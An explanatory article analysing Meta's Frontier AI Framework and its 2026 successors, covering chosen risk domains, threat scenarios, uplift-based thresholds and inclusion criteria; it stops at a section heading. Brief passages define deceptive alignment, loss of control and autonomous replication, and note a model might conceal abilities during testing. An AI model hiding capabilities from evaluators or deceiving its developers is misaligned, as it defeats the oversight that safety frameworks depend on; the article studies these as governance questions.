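# How Meta's Frontier AI Framework chose its risks: threat scenarios, cyberattack, and chemical and biological weapons

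## Meta's framework, its versions and the commitments behind it

The Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025, is a policy in which Meta (2025) set out how it would decide whether an advanced AI model was too dangerous to develop further or to release. The policy covers only catastrophic outcomes, which Meta defined as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms to humanity that could plausibly result from access to such a model. It groups these outcomes into two risk domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta left out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, automated AI research and the loss of human control over AI systems, although other developers had included each of them in their own lists.

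Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* succeeded the Frontier AI Framework in April 2026 and added loss of control as a third domain. In October 2026, Meta referred to another framework under a new name.

### What a frontier safety framework does

"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) defines a frontier safety framework, or frontier safety policy, as a company's published protocol for keeping the risks of building and deploying such models at an acceptable level. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. METR concedes that nobody has settled what an "acceptable level" is.

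Most of these policies follow the same steps. The company first chooses its threat models, which are plausible ways an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. For each one, it sets a threshold, usually a level of ability at which the model would pose a severe risk without new protections. It then tests its models against the threshold, typically during training and before and after deployment. When a model comes close to the threshold, the company tightens its security against theft and limits what users can get out of the model. If those protections fall short, many of the policies require the company to halt deployment, and some also require it to halt development.

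The later steps depend on the first, because a risk left out of the threat models gets no threshold, and without a threshold no test result can oblige the company to stop. The list of two domains therefore determines which risks can trigger the framework's rules on development and release. Meta described the framework as one part of a wider governance programme and stated that it did not reflect every risk the company assesses. Meta may have studied persuasion at length, for example, but because persuasion is not on the list, nothing it found could trigger those rules.

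### The promise made in Seoul

Meta had promised nine months earlier to publish a document of this kind. In May 2024, it was one of sixteen organisations that accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The others included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France.

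The second of the text's eight numbered paragraphs is the most relevant here. It commits signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close their models are to crossing them. It also commits them to explain how they chose the thresholds, take input from trusted actors (including their home governments, where appropriate) and give specific examples of situations in which their models would pose an intolerable risk. Under the fourth paragraph, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue developing and deploying it only if it judges that the residual risk (what remains after its protections) would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

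The text does not list the severe risks. Each company picks its own and may base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or other relevant factors. At the close of the Seoul summit, twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk. That agreement was between states and did not bind companies.

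So a company could satisfy the commitments on this point with either two domains or five. The Seoul text explains why Meta has a framework and why it uses thresholds. It very probably also explains the framework's date, since the Paris summit opened a week later, on 10 February 2025. It does not explain the choice of domains, which Meta made itself.

Meta was neither early nor especially late in meeting the deadline. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, and four companies had joined the original sixteen signatories.

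### Meta as a publisher of open models

In early 2025, Meta released its models differently from most of its large American rivals. A model's weights are the numbers, many billions in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A developer of closed models keeps the weights on its own servers and gives people access through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, block requests, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

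A developer of open-weight models publishes their numerical weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a model privately and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a language or a trade, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

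Meta's Llama models of 2023 and 2024 were open in this sense, and Fortune (2025) described them as highly successful. It also reported that Llama 4, released two months after the framework, was widely considered a flop. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued publicly for open-source AI, and Meta stated in the framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly, within the framework's processes. Meta also considered sharing weights good for safety, because outside researchers could examine the models.

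The same outlook shaped the framework's terms for releasing models. Meta gave three examples: "closed deployment" within the company or its own products, "limited release" to a small set of trusted partners, and "full release" for open research and development. The only broad release beyond Meta's own products was therefore an open one. The April 2026 framework has five categories and lists "closed release" and "open release" separately. The Seoul commitments did not restrict open release, since their clauses on protecting weights concern weights that a company has not released.

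Uplift, a term Meta used throughout its writing on risk, is how much better people do a task with the model than with existing resources alone. An uplift study measures this by comparing a group that works with the model to a control group that works without it. By Meta's definition, the control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so a new model will show no uplift if an existing one helps people just as much, however capable the new model is. Meta's 2025 thresholds for releasing or withholding a model depended on uplift, and its threshold for stopping development depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

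### Meta's list beside three others

Many companies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. Meta's framework includes the first two but leaves out nuclear weapons and radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

The table is historical and follows the comparison METR made in March 2025, a month after Meta's framework appeared. It sets Meta beside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies METR had already analysed in 2024. "Autonomous replication" is a model's ability to copy itself across servers and keep itself running. "Deceptive alignment" describes a model that appears to share its developers' aims while they are watching but otherwise pursues different ones.

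| Risk domain, early 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autonomous replication | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deceptive alignment | No | No | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | No | Yes | No | No |

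None of the four companies covered every risk in the table, and Meta's list included cyberattack, which Anthropic's lacked. But only Meta omitted radiological and nuclear weapons, and only Meta omitted automated AI research. METR examined twelve policies and named help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research as the three most common threat models, of which Meta covered the first two.

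Both of Meta's domains concern people who deliberately use a model to do harm. But each of the other three companies listed at least one danger that could arise without a malicious user, such as AI research that speeds up beyond anyone's capacity to check it, or a model that deceives its own developers.

Meta's list looks much narrower beside those of the leading developers than beside those of the whole field. Outside this group of four, G42, a technology firm in the United Arab Emirates, named only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and offered them as an initial list. By a count of METR's entries, seven of the twelve policies covered CBRN weapons as a whole and six covered automated AI research, so Meta was one of five that did not cover the first and one of six that did not cover the second.

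The other companies have since changed their lists. In the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic's list has gained cyber operations, OpenAI's has shrunk to biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's consists of CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. OpenAI has thus dropped nuclear weapons and persuasion, two of the domains that Meta never had, while Google DeepMind has moved towards covering persuasion. Meta's entry is the same as in March. Companies revise these documents often, so the December lists may also be out of date.

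### The versions

The 2025 framework is labelled "Version 1.1", but Meta's records show no difference in substance from a version 1.0. Meta described version 1.1 as the first iteration of its framework, and the change log at the end of the April 2026 framework has a single entry for 2025, dated 3 February and marked "Initial version". A small correction soon after publication would explain the numbering, but the log has no entry for one.

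The second edition is dated 7 April 2026. Meta presented it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on Muse Spark, the model it was then deploying. The edition renamed the framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and covered three risk domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Meta used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer steer, alter, confine or switch off AI systems capable of significant effects in the world, and have no feasible way of regaining that power. It placed automated AI research within this domain, as an ability that could help cause such a situation.

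Meta also named radiological and nuclear weapons, and physical autonomy (for instance, an AI system that directs a swarm of drones), as "emerging" areas. Persuasion was not on this list. Meta thought the emerging risks might prove catastrophic and deserved investigation, but left them out of the framework because it judged the available evaluation methods too immature. As of April 2026, a worrying result on nuclear weapons would therefore still not have moved a model across a threshold.

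Other changes in that edition affect how Meta uses the list of domains. The main test for a dangerous model became whether it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, a lower bar than uniquely enabling one. Meta also committed to publishing a preparedness report, an account of its risk assessment, with each open or closed release of a frontier model, and it redefined which models the framework covers.

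The 2025 text defined frontier models inconsistently. Its section on scope referred to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments do, but its glossary mentioned only models that exceed them. Read literally, the glossary would have excluded a model that only matched the most advanced ones. Since April 2026 a model has counted as frontier if Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it, or if its abilities in one of the risk domains pass a comparative test. A model passes that test if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in the domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere. It also passes if it is likely to equal or surpass a model that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards. In this edition the domains therefore determine what Meta tests for and help determine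 which models it has to test, so adding loss of control as a domain widened both.

The third name, "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", appeared on 13 October 2026, when Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta said it trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models in line with the framework's standards. In the announcement, Meta gave no version number or list of domains and did not say whether the new framework replaces the April one or only renames it. Searches did not find the framework's text.

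The best available evidence of the October framework's scope is the model card, the technical summary that Meta issued with Muse Wonder. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), the card covers three kinds of risk: cybersecurity, misuse of the models for chemical or biological harm, and loss of human control over AI. These are the same three domains as in April 2026, which suggests that the October framework kept them. But the card is indirect evidence, and the framework could contain a further domain or another emerging area that the card does not cover.

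## From catastrophic outcomes to threat scenarios and release thresholds

Meta described its 2025 framework as "outcomes-led". The company chose the catastrophes it had to prevent, then worked out how someone might use an AI model to cause each one, and planned to test whether a model would make that possible. The results would put the model at one of three risk levels. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model, keep a high-risk model inside the company and release a moderate-risk one.

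### One attack, from workshop to release decision

The outcome that Meta labelled "Cyber 1", an automated attack on a company's computer network, shows how the steps fit together.

The procedure began with threat modelling workshops, which Meta planned to hold periodically and before building any model that it expected to go significantly beyond the current frontier. Meta's specialists, joined by outsiders where relevant, would look for catastrophic outcomes, and ways of causing them, that the framework did not yet cover.

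The workshops would first identify a catastrophic outcome. In Cyber 1, the outcome is that an AI system compromises a large company's network from end to end without human help, even though the company follows good security practice. For example, the company has installed every software patch and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

The experts then mapped the causal pathway, the chain of events through which someone with access to the model could cause the catastrophe. Meta warned that these pathways are often extremely complex and involve many things besides the model. In the network attack, the attacker might also have to choose a victim, rent computers to run the model on and turn stolen files into money.

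A threat scenario covers a part of the pathway that Meta could simulate. In the scenario for Cyber 1, the model breaks into the network, gives itself wider access rights, moves from machine to machine, finds the sensitive data and copies it out. The attacker might want a ransom or the company's most valuable intellectual property. Meta also required that the automated attack be much cheaper than hiring criminals on the black market, or take little time, or both.

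The experts used the scenario to derive the enabling capabilities, meaning what a model must be able to do for the attack to succeed. Meta published one example for Cyber 1. The model must reliably solve complex "capture the flag" challenges as well as a professional would. These are hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Outsiders cannot check whether the full lists of steps and capabilities are complete because Meta withheld them, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

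Testing started on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Meta called this first round an "absence validation test" because it tested whether the model lacked the capabilities the scenario required. If the model did poorly at the hacking challenges, Meta would keep training and monitoring it. Only a model that performed well enough on all the enabling capabilities would go on to further tests.

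The first round rules models out with little effort, but it depends heavily on its list of capabilities. A model that lacks one of them would pass the round, even if an attacker could supply the missing skill or get it from another program. Meta partly allowed for this by planning to test models with the tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a long task in steps) that the attacker in the scenario might use.

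The second round tested whether the model would enable the scenario itself. The obvious test for Cyber 1 uses a mock company network with its defences switched on, although Meta did not describe one until 2026. Evaluators could also consider an attacker's budget and access to computing power. Meta might run uplift studies to tell high-risk models from moderate-risk ones.

Meta then assigned a risk level. It set no passing score because it considered the science of evaluation not yet robust enough to provide definitive numbers. Instead, experts would discuss the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment of uplift.

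In the final step, the release decision, reviewers would assess the residual risk after mitigations such as further training or misuse filters. A leadership team would then approve the release or ask for more tests or mitigations. For any model below the critical level, Meta would also weigh the expected benefits. Meta could release a model with open weights if it was rated moderate on every scenario, including Cyber 1.

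### Outcomes and capabilities as starting points

Most other developers started from capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, compares the two approaches for biological risk in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A capability threshold identifies something a model can do that might pose unacceptable risk without safeguards. An outcome-based threshold starts from a scenario and depends on how much the model would help a malicious user carry it out. The Forum cites Meta's framework as its example of the outcome-based approach.

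According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers find capability thresholds easier to measure than thresholds based on the probability or severity of harm, though capability is a less direct sign of danger. Outcome-based thresholds connect a model directly to real-world harm, but realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write and test.

In the network case, a company with a capability threshold might require safeguards as soon as its model solved hacking challenges at a professional level. Under Meta's procedure, the same result would only lead to more tests. Meta argued that people can use the same capability for good or ill, and said it wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model because of a single ability. This argument is persuasive in cybersecurity, where being able to find a hole in a network is as useful to the people who have to close it as it is to attackers.

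The two approaches are closer in practice than Meta implies. Anthropic's lower threshold for CBRN weapons was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, produce or deploy them. Meta's nearest equivalent was a scenario in which small groups with low or moderate skill gain what they need to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. The Frontier Model Forum lists both in one table and treats them as slight variations on the same core threshold. Anthropic's definition of the capability already includes the harm, and Meta's scenario largely describes what people could do with the model's help.

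In its 2025 wording, Cyber 1 barely describes an outcome. It treats the automated break-in itself as the catastrophe and doesn't mention deaths or any sum of money, so another company could have used the same sentence as a capability threshold. In April 2026, Meta rewrote the outcome as a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", which brought Cyber 1 closer to Meta's own method.

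Meta gave two main arguments for starting from outcomes. The first was that capabilities will change as the technology develops, while the outcomes people want to prevent "tend to be more enduring". Meta claimed only that its thresholds would be "somewhat durable", and it expected to add or remove outcomes over time.

The April 2026 edition provides a first check of that claim and supports it fairly well. All six original outcomes remained fourteen months later, under the same labels. Meta had reworded the three on cybersecurity and widened one on biological weapons to include chemical ones, but their subjects were the same. The details under these outcomes had changed much more. For Cyber 1, Meta replaced success at hacking challenges with a longer set of abilities, including running a full intrusion against a hardened network without setting off its alarms.

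Meta's 2025 thresholds could shift even when the listed outcomes stayed the same, because they measured a model against whatever else was available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" problem. As general resources improve, each new model can seem to add little, while the absolute danger grows. Anthropic's baseline was the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI's was the tools of 2021, while Meta and Amazon used current baselines. A baseline fixed to one year becomes less realistic over time, and the Forum considers the choice between fixed and current baselines an open question. Under Meta's approach, a model with exactly the same abilities could count as high-risk in one year and moderate-risk in the next.

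Meta also argued that starting from outcomes helped it set priorities. It wrote that the approach let it identify the most urgent outcomes, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, instead of spreading its efforts over "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present.

This argument is weaker, because experts in a workshop can think of as many catastrophes as dangerous capabilities, and starting with the catastrophes does not rank them. Meta narrowed its list by applying four criteria to each candidate and using its experts' judgement, and a company could filter a list of capabilities in the same way. Anthropic defined its thresholds by capability and still had only two domains in early 2025. Meta also conceded that experts disagreed considerably about how AI would develop and how soon, so a workshop with different experts might have chosen different priorities.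 In April 2026, Meta dropped the remark about theoretical risks and wrote that the approach also allowed it to evaluate "emergent, less substantiated risks".

### Sufficient or necessary

In its 2025 framework, Meta called its threat scenarios "potentially sufficient" to bring about a catastrophic outcome. It also wrote that if a model does not uniquely enable a scenario, "we know that our model cannot be used to realize the catastrophic outcome". That conclusion does not follow, because the model could still be used to bring about the same outcome through a different scenario.

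The second statement does not follow from the first. A stolen key may be sufficient for getting into a house, but a burglar without one can still climb through a window. Meta could conclude from a failed test that the outcome is out of reach only if its scenarios were necessary, meaning that nobody could reach the outcome without going through them.

Meta treated its threat scenarios as necessary for the catastrophic outcomes because it considered each one "an essential part" of the pathway. It argued that a barrier remained as long as the model could not get past that part. This works when there is only one pathway. If the only way to steal the files is to get into the network, a model that cannot get in cannot steal them. But some outcomes on Meta's list can be reached by more than one route. For the spread of high-impact biological weapons among skilled groups, Meta wrote one scenario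 in which the group obtains and scales up a high-impact agent, and another in which it improves a less dangerous one. Either might lead to the outcome, so neither is necessary. A model would have to fail at both to show that a barrier remained, and even then only if no third route existed.

Cyber 1 avoids this difficulty only because its scenario almost restates its outcome. A model that cannot automate the whole attack cannot bring about a fully automated attack. It might still do nine-tenths of the work for a criminal who handles the rest by hand, and the company would lose the same files. A model's failure on the test therefore rules out the outcome as Meta worded it, but the underlying harm remains possible.

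The word "uniquely" causes a further problem. A model can fail to uniquely enable a scenario either because it cannot carry out the attack or because another model can carry it out too. In the second case no barrier remains, so Meta's inference fails even for a scenario that is necessary.

Meta interpreted successful tests much more cautiously than failed ones. It wrote that executing a scenario "does not necessarily mean that the catastrophic outcome is realizable", because other barriers might remain. That reasoning is right for a step that is necessary but not sufficient. In effect, Meta treated its scenarios as necessary steps when interpreting both kinds of result, whatever it called them. The practical risk lies in the failed tests, because those results would allow a model's release.

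The April 2026 wording is more careful. Meta no longer calls scenarios an essential part of the pathway. It now says they "endeavor to simulate and measure the end-to-end pathways", and concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every one. A poor result on the early tests still keeps a model at the lowest risk level, but Meta no longer presents that result as proof that the model cannot be used for the outcome.

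### "Uniquely enable" and the three levels

In the 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level if it would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario. Meta defined "uniquely enable" in its glossary as being an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome. The test was counterfactual, with a model meeting the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

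Suppose that Meta has trained model A, that a rival already offers model B, and that either could carry out the whole attack on the company network. Without A, the attacker would still succeed by using B, so A is not unique and Meta would not rate it critical. If the rival followed the same rule, it could decline to rate B critical because A would still be available. Neither model would then be rated critical, although the attack would be impossible if neither existed.

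Model A does not fit the definition of the high level either. Meta reserved that level for a model that gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out, and A does enable it. That leaves the moderate level, which is for models that give no significant uplift. The control group in an uplift study may use existing AI models, so people with A might do no better than people with B. In that case, the definitions would allow Meta to release a model that can run the entire attack. Meta did not say that it would do so, and its decision-makers were free to be stricter, but the definitions did not require them to be.

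This result has a serious defence based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible. If criminals already have B, withholding A protects nobody and denies A to everyone with a good use for it. But this defence depends on B being a real substitute for A. If B runs only on its developer's servers, refuses requests for help with attacks and is monitored for abuse by staff, a criminal would much prefer a copy of A with the refusals removed. Meta's definition does not specify whether a model with such safeguards counts as an alternative.

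Meta would stop developing a model at the critical risk level and limit access to a small number of experts. It would not release a high-risk model, and would restrict access to a core research team while staff tried to reduce the risk to moderate. Meta could release a moderate-risk model with any mitigations needed given the test results and the type of release.

A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's post about the framework on the online forum LessWrong objected that the high and critical levels may not differ in practice. Much in the text supports this objection. Meta would release neither kind of model, would restrict access to both, and would first try to reduce the risk of either to moderate. No measurement separated "significant uplift" from unique enablement, so the boundary was a matter of judgement. The security rules also overlap, and oddly, Meta qualified only its promise for the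 critical level, where it would protect a model against theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

One real difference between the levels is that Meta could keep training a high-risk model but had to pause work on a critical one. A pause would be a serious setback for a developer racing against others. It is less clear whether Meta would ever have had to pause, because the critical level also required that the company be unable to mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A company that planned to publish a model's weights could switch to internal use only, and might then find that it could mitigate the risk. Elsewhere in the same document, Meta made unique enablement alone enough for the critical level and treated mitigation as a separate question, which would make the level much easier to reach.

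### From critical to high

Meta could lower a critical rating after further threat modelling. When a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development, try to mitigate the risk, and hold a new threat modelling exercise to check whether any other barriers to the catastrophe remained. If the experts found one, Meta would add it to the framework as a new threat scenario and run its assessments again. The model could then "move to the High threshold in the new iteration of the Framework". If the experts found none, development would stay paused until Meta had identified adequate mitigations.

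A model might, for example, break into the mock company network and steal the files. The experts could then meet again and conclude that the attacker must still collect and launder a ransom before the damage is done. If they wrote a scenario for the laundering and the model failed at it, Meta could lower the rating to high. Training could then resume, but the model would stay unreleased.

The rule has a reasonable basis, since a scenario is only part of a pathway, and testing only that part does not show whether the catastrophe is possible. Meta also had to turn the supposed barrier into a scenario it could test, so a vague assurance that something else would stop the attacker was not enough.

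Still, the rule let Meta change a threshold after a model had crossed it. A determined team can nearly always find another barrier, some further step an attacker would have to complete, and the people looking for one would work for a company that had just paused an expensive project. Meta required outside experts only where it judged them relevant.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the definition of the critical level. A model was critical if it uniquely enabled "at least one" scenario. Adding a second scenario could not change that, because the model would still enable the first. For the rating to fall, Meta would have to remove the original scenario or merge the two into one longer attack that the model could not complete. Meta reserved the right to remove scenarios that no longer met its criteria, but it did not explain whether it had removal or merging in mind here.

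The April 2026 framework does not contain this rule. Meta kept the general power to drop outcomes and scenarios and promised to publish a justification with each update.

### The thresholds since April 2026

In the April 2026 version, the main test is whether a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome, which means it is "a material factor" in that outcome. Meta kept "uniquely enable" as the test for one of the two ways to reach the critical level. The table compares the two versions.

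| Level | 2025: which models | 2025: consequence | April 2026: which models | April 2026: consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
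| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |

The new test changes the result for the two equal models. If an attacker used model A to rob the company, A would be a material factor in the crime even if model B were also available. Meta rewrote the Cyber 1 scenario to match. It now compares the attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so B's availability can no longer lower A's risk rating. Model A might have been rated moderate in 2025 but would now very probably be rated high. Some of the old ambiguity remains, because Meta's definition of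 an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models.

The 2026 scenario also covers partial help from AI. The 2025 scenario required complete automation against state-of-the-art defences, whereas in the 2026 version an AI system substantially contributes to the break-in and the victim has only the security typical of its kind. One of the harder tests Meta lists for Cyber 1 is whether the model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back. A criminal who does a tenth of the work by hand is therefore within scope. Meta also treats a model as provisionally high-risk if it does well enough on the simple hacking challenges, and will not go ahead with the planned deployment until it has finished the harder tests.

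Meta replaced one undefined phrase with another, and still has not defined how large a contribution must be to count as material. The Frontier Model Forum had noticed the same gap in 2025 across the industry's biological thresholds, which all relied on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and left developers to judge what they meant.

The consequences became more permissive while the tests became stricter. Meta states in its change log that, at every risk level, it may now proceed once it has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For high-risk models this is a smaller change than the new label suggests, because the 2025 framework already told staff to mitigate such a model until its risk was moderate, and a moderate model could be released. The main difference is that the label now typically describes the model's risk before mitigation. Since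 April 2026, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk have assigned the level from tests that typically use a version of the model without safety mitigations, so a publicly released model can still be rated "high".

Meta has already used the rule this way. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) records that the model reached the high level before mitigation and that Meta released it after judging the residual risk moderate or lower in every domain. Help Net Security reported that, in October, Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder would reach the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. Meta again judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Under such a rule, public safety depends more on whether the mitigations work than on the rating, and an open-weight model's mitigations would have to withstand people who can retrain it.

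The change at the critical level is harder to assess. Meta removed "stop development", the most forceful commitment in the 2025 framework. But that commitment was conditional, since work could resume once Meta had "identified" adequate mitigations. Meta now requires itself to define, implement and validate them first, which is more demanding. A model can also now reach the critical level if it could contribute to a catastrophe while still in development, before anyone outside the company has access.

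But the 2026 text is inconsistent about whether development of a critical model can continue. Meta says in one passage that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because too many people would have to work with the model. The next sentence allows development to continue if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The table of thresholds has a looser condition, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and does not define acceptable.

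## The four criteria a risk had to meet

Threat modelling workshops can identify far more possible catastrophes than a company can test for. In 2025, Meta used four criteria to narrow them down. It sought to include only risks that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

| Criterion | What it required in 2025 | What it removes | Change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
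| Plausible | Experts can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate | Harms that nobody can trace to the use of a model, or that nobody can yet test for | None |
| Catastrophic | The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Serious but limited harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool | None |
| Net new | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome, as described, with existing tools and resources | Harms that the same kind of person can already cause at the same scale and cost | General-purpose AI no longer counts among the existing tools |
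| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Slow harms that people could still put right, such as job losses spread over many years | Same wording, with a new statement that other company processes deal with gradual or partly remediable harms |

Meta gave no examples of risks it had rejected, so the hiring tool and the job losses are only illustrations. In both 2025 and 2026, it set no threshold for "catastrophic" in deaths or money, so its experts had to judge which outcomes were devastating enough to qualify.

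Meta also did not publish the candidate risks its experts considered, or say which criterion each rejected risk failed to meet. Outsiders can apply the criteria themselves, but they can check how Meta applied them only by looking at the risks it included.

### Plausible and testable

Meta's definition of a plausible risk requires a causal pathway from the model to catastrophe and a scenario that testers can simulate. The first requirement is close to the everyday meaning of "plausible", that something might well happen. The second depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. Suppose experts agree on how an AI system could cause a disaster and think it likely, but nobody knows how to simulate any part of it. That risk would not meet the definition, but it would if somebody later invented a good simulation, even though the danger had not increased.

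Physical autonomy, one of the emerging risks of April 2026, shows that in practice a risk also needed a mature test. Meta wrote an outcome and a drone-swarm scenario for it, and sketched a first test in which the model would have to fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house. If a model failed, Meta might rule out the danger for that model. This seems to be a causal pathway with a scenario that testers could simulate, which is all the written criterion asks for. But Meta considered the tests immature, so it gave physical autonomy no threshold.

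Meta said its criteria would help make the framework "implementable" and allow "evidence-led decisions". This reasoning has some merit, because a threshold commits the company to act on a test result. If nobody can produce the result, the company will either never act or act whenever its managers feel uneasy, and outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its commitment.

Critics of the industry want measurable thresholds too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, which assesses how such companies manage risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. If Meta had listed more risks that can't be tested, its framework would have had more thresholds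 like these.

One objection is that, under Meta's rule, the least understood risks get the least attention. A risk without a test gets no threshold, which gives the company less reason to fund a test. Stelling and colleagues also explain why waiting for evidence is dangerous in this field. Older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, but some AI catastrophes could be global or irreversible and leave little chance to learn. Dangerous abilities may appear before safeguards are ready. A model might also conceal an ability during testing, which would make the results falsely reassuring.

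Meta's defence justifies requiring a test before setting a threshold, but not leaving a risk out altogether, because a company can name a risk, commit to building a test by a certain date and report on its progress. Meta does list emerging risks, but it gives no dates for building tests for them.

Meta was also less strict about measuring the risks it included, since it set no passing scores for them in 2025. On the day of publication, Zach Stein-Perlman noted in his post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that the document gave "No details on risk assessment". Readers could see that Meta considered cyberattack and biological weapons testable but could not inspect the tests.

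### Net new and the moving baseline

In 2025, a risk counted as "net new" only if nobody could currently achieve the outcome as described "with existing tools and resources". The description could include the scale of the harm, the kind of person causing it and the cost. A known chemical weapon might therefore count as net new if the description specified a small group with little training, even if an army could already use it.

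Meta applied the net new criterion to outcomes, whereas it used uplift tests to compare models. Failing this criterion has larger consequences than failing an uplift test, because if an outcome is no longer net new, Meta can drop it from the list, along with its scenarios, tests and thresholds, for every later model.

Much depends on whether an AI model already on the market counts as an existing tool. Meta did not settle this in 2025, although its definition of an uplift study included such models among existing resources.

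Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Suppose that Muse Spark had let criminals break into company networks at a tenth of the previous price. In fact, Meta judged the model's remaining risks acceptable in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

The attack was net new in March because nobody could have carried it out at that price, but by July anyone with suitable access to Muse Spark could. Under the 2025 wording, with AI models counted as tools, the attack would no longer have been net new when Meta assessed Muse Spark 1.1. If Meta then removed the outcome from its list, the new model could carry out the attack without coming near a threshold.

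Meta could avoid this by redescribing the outcome, for instance as the same attack at a twentieth of the original price. But it would then be comparing each model only with the previous one, which is the "shifting goalpost" problem again. Rivals' releases would also raise the baseline. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

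In April 2026 Meta changed the baseline to existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". In the example, this excludes Muse Spark and every rival's general-purpose model from the baseline. The network attack therefore stays on the list in July, and for as long as criminals would need general-purpose AI to carry it out. This wording applied to both Muse Spark models, which Meta assessed under the April framework.

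The change brought Meta's framework closer to Google DeepMind's. In the passage that METR quotes, Google DeepMind compares the expected harm from CBRN weapons with a "baseline without generative AI".

Meta's new baseline can still rise because it excludes only general-purpose AI. Specialised programs for biological design still count as existing tools, and several of Meta's scenarios for skilled groups already assume that the groups use them. If these programs improved enough to make an outcome possible on their own, that outcome would no longer count as net new, even though the danger from it had grown.

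Meta did not mention the new baseline in the framework's change log, although it promised to use the log to justify its changes. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. The unrecorded change made it easier for a risk to qualify, so Meta had no reason to hide it. But anyone who relied on the log would have missed one of the new edition's more important improvements.

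### Slow harms with a remedy

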